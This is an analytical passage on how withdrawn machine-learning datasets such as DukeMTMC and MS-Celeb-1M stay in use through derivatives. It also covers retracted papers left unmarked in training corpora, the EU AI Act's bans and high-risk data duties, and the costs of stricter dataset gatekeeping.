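Paullada and colleagues describe Joanna Radin's history of the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset. The US National Institutes of Health collected the data from the Akimel O'odham people of the Gila River reservation, where diabetes is common. Programmers have since used the dataset thousands of times as a practice exercise, including for work unrelated to diabetes. Taking part in research has not significantly reduced diabetes in the community. A datasheet could record where the data came from but would probably leave out the rest of this history.

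Denton and colleagues published a research plan rather than results, and expected to study only a handful of datasets in depth. The method is too slow for most datasets on a site such as Kaggle, but it suits the few that a whole field relies on.

### Why withdrawn datasets stay in use

DukeMTMC consisted of surveillance video from eight cameras on Duke University's campus. Its makers recorded the video in 2014, without the consent of the people filmed, to test software that tracks people from one camera to another. They took the dataset down in 2019 after press coverage and an investigation by two researchers.

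In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed 946 papers that cited one of three face or person datasets, or material derived from them. The datasets included DukeMTMC and Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, both taken offline in 2019. In a 20% sample, papers published in 2020 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times, which suggests roughly 365 and 270 total uses in the year after withdrawal. The true totals are probably higher, because the researchers knew they had missed some derivatives.

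The original DukeMTMC could not be found anywhere, but two derived datasets still contained its images. One of them, DukeMTMC-ReID, consists of pictures of individual people cropped from the video, and researchers used it much more often than the original. A derivative like this can apparently be produced automatically, which takes far less work than filming and labelling people again. MS-Celeb-1M itself was still available from two archive sites, and 20 GitHub repositories offered models trained on it, which would keep working even if every photo were deleted.

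The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC failed to tell people clearly to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because a research challenge was over. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the rules of the university's ethics board, but not through an official channel. The dataset's website simply stopped loading.

Licences did not prevent the spread either. MS-Celeb-1M was licensed only for non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on it, and 18 of them had licences that permitted commercial use. Derived datasets can also introduce new harms. Seven of the 41 that the team examined added labels to the pictures, including gender, race and "attractiveness". The makers of an unlabelled photo collection may therefore have no control over how later versions portray people.

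### Evidence from 2026

Researchers were still using data from MS-Celeb-1M in 2026. *FunFace* (2026), a paper on face recognition, acknowledges that the dataset was withdrawn but reports results with data derived from it, to allow a fair comparison with earlier work. *How Private is Private?* (2026) lists another derivative among its sources and describes it as "research-only". The wish for fair comparisons is understandable, but each paper that reports such results gives later researchers the same reason to use the data.

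Withdrawal can also make faults harder to study. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) audited WebFace42M, a face photo dataset, and found that some of the people in it also appear in the tests used to measure face recognition, which makes the software look more accurate than it is. The official site no longer distributes WebFace42M, so other researchers can't obtain a copy to check the audit. The paper also states that, as far as its authors know, nobody has withdrawn any of the datasets they used. Without a public notice, it is hard to tell a withdrawal from an ordinary end to distribution.

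Publishers face a similar problem when they retract papers, as they did with those based on the autism photos. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific writing used to train language models. In 115 of 145 sampled cases (79%), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A model trained on peS2o could learn a paper's claims with no sign that the publisher had withdrawn them.

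### What hosts, conferences and publishers can do

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2021) found no standard way to withdraw a dataset and proposed one, including checks before publication. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reported that there was still no standard process, and that creators often gave no reason or instructions when they withdrew data. It recommends that hosting sites record each version of a dataset and name a person responsible for it. Paullada and colleagues warn that a central list of withdrawn datasets won't be enough unless researchers have training and incentives to consult it.

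Ciston wrote that careful dataset practices were becoming a requirement at top conferences and journals. But requiring authors to disclose a dataset's problems is weaker than requiring them to avoid the dataset, and *FunFace* shows that a paper can disclose the problems and still use the data. Publishers could ask for the name and version of every dataset, including derivatives, and reject papers that use withdrawn ones, except for audits.

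Some dataset creators now plan for withdrawal from the start. *BabelFake* (2026) describes a set of real and faked videos that only approved researchers will receive. Its creators will keep a record of recipients, who must delete a participant's data if that person withdraws. They acknowledge that they can't recall copies, but they will know whom to contact. *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) presents an image dataset with a licence that forbids biometric uses, but notes that a determined adversary could ignore it.

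Controlled access mainly protects the people in the data and makes deliberate misuse harder. It does almost nothing about spurious correlations, because a model trained by an approved researcher will learn them just as easily.

### What the EU AI Act bans

The AI Act, a European Union law from 2024, regulates AI systems and models more than datasets. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists eight practices that have been illegal since February 2025. Four of them are particularly relevant:

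- assessing or predicting whether someone will commit a crime, if the assessment relies solely on profiling or personality traits
- inferring people's emotions from biometric data, such as their face or voice, in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation
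- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases.

The ban on biometric categorisation does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. This exception is useful for audits like Girrbach and colleagues', which rely on estimates of race. Read literally, it might also allow someone to label portraits with guessed sexual orientations. The requirement that datasets be lawfully acquired limits this somewhat, because EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive personal data.

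The Act also has exemptions for research, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* covers in its guide to the amended law. A university could probably repeat Wang and Kosinski's study without breaching the ban, and the ban does not cover publishing a dataset in itself. So the Act can stop a company from selling an ill-founded system while researchers continue to publish benchmarks for the same task.

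### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act permits many other sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, but classes them as high-risk. Developers of these systems will have to document where their data came from and how they labelled it, look for biases and gaps, and state their assumptions about what the data measure. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose.

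These duties should help reveal missing groups. Developers must also consider the setting where people will use the system, and may then notice shortcuts that fail there. The duty to state assumptions comes closest to addressing construct validity, but stating an assumption is much easier than defending it. A company could state that a minute of video measures leadership, balance its data by gender and accent, and still have a meaningless label. The duty will prevent this only if regulators ask for evidence.

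The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

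The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment did not weaken any rule already in force. The amendment also added bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and these bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Another provision covers the use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, since a developer can't easily check how a system treats an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. The National Law Review reported that when the Commission proposed this change, the EU's data protection bodies advised limiting such use to what is strictly necessary.

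The Act would probably treat the commercial or official use of these systems as follows:

| System | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Sexual orientation from faces | Ban since February 2025 |
| Future criminality from faces alone | Ban since February 2025 |
| Emotions of employees or pupils from faces | Ban since February 2025, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Emotions of shoppers from faces | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
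| Personality or leadership of job applicants | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Intelligence from written answers, for college admission | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Autism from children's faces | High-risk duties from August 2028, if it counts as a regulated medical device |

The bans depend more on the trait and the setting than on whether the science is sound. A system that infers emotions from facial expressions is illegal in an office but not in a shop, although expressions are no better evidence of emotion in a shop. Personality, intelligence and gender are not on the list of traits that nobody may infer from biometric data, so a company may still, for example, classify faces as male or female.

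### The case against heavier gatekeeping

Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July amendment mostly just provided more time. Stricter control of datasets would raise further objections.

The first is cost. Gebru and colleagues accept that datasheets take time and may expose an organisation to legal risk, for instance by revealing proprietary information. Large companies can pay for this more easily than students can. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) describes how creators already have to maintain their own datasets. Students graduate, grants end and links break, so researchers choose datasets with institutional backing over more relevant ones. Compulsory approval would probably make this worse unless somebody else paid for it. Princeton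 CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* suggests a larger role for that resource, a proposed public facility for academic researchers in the United States that could host datasets.

It is also unclear who should decide. Conference reviewers often know little about the subjects that datasets cover, and whether a correlation is spurious depends on the intended use. A hurried committee might judge a project by how its topic sounds. It could reject a carefully controlled study of facial development in autistic children, or Datta and colleagues' audit of how image models depict gay people, while approving a benchmark on an uncontroversial topic with meaningless labels. Researchers who expected this might avoid sensitive subjects, including discrimination.

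The most serious objection seems to be that if releasing data brings mainly paperwork and bad publicity, companies have a good reason to keep it private, where its faults can go unnoticed. *Large image datasets* (2020), the audit that led to the removal of Tiny Images, credits ImageNet with allowing outsiders to examine it, unlike secretive datasets. Open access also made the audits of LAION and SNLI possible. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but outsiders cannot use a summary to search the data for slurs or count who appears beside words about crime.

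These objections are strong against a single approval process for every dataset, but weaker against rules for datasets that claim to reveal sensitive traits in identifiable people. Such datasets are a small share of the total, and mistakes about them can do serious harm. A host can also withdraw a dataset without deleting it. Peng and colleagues cite Crawford and Paglen's concern that datasets may disappear while systems trained on them remain in use. A host could end general downloads, publish the reason, list the known derivatives and keep a copy for approved auditors. This would cost more than deleting the files, but researchers could still investigate what had gone wrong.
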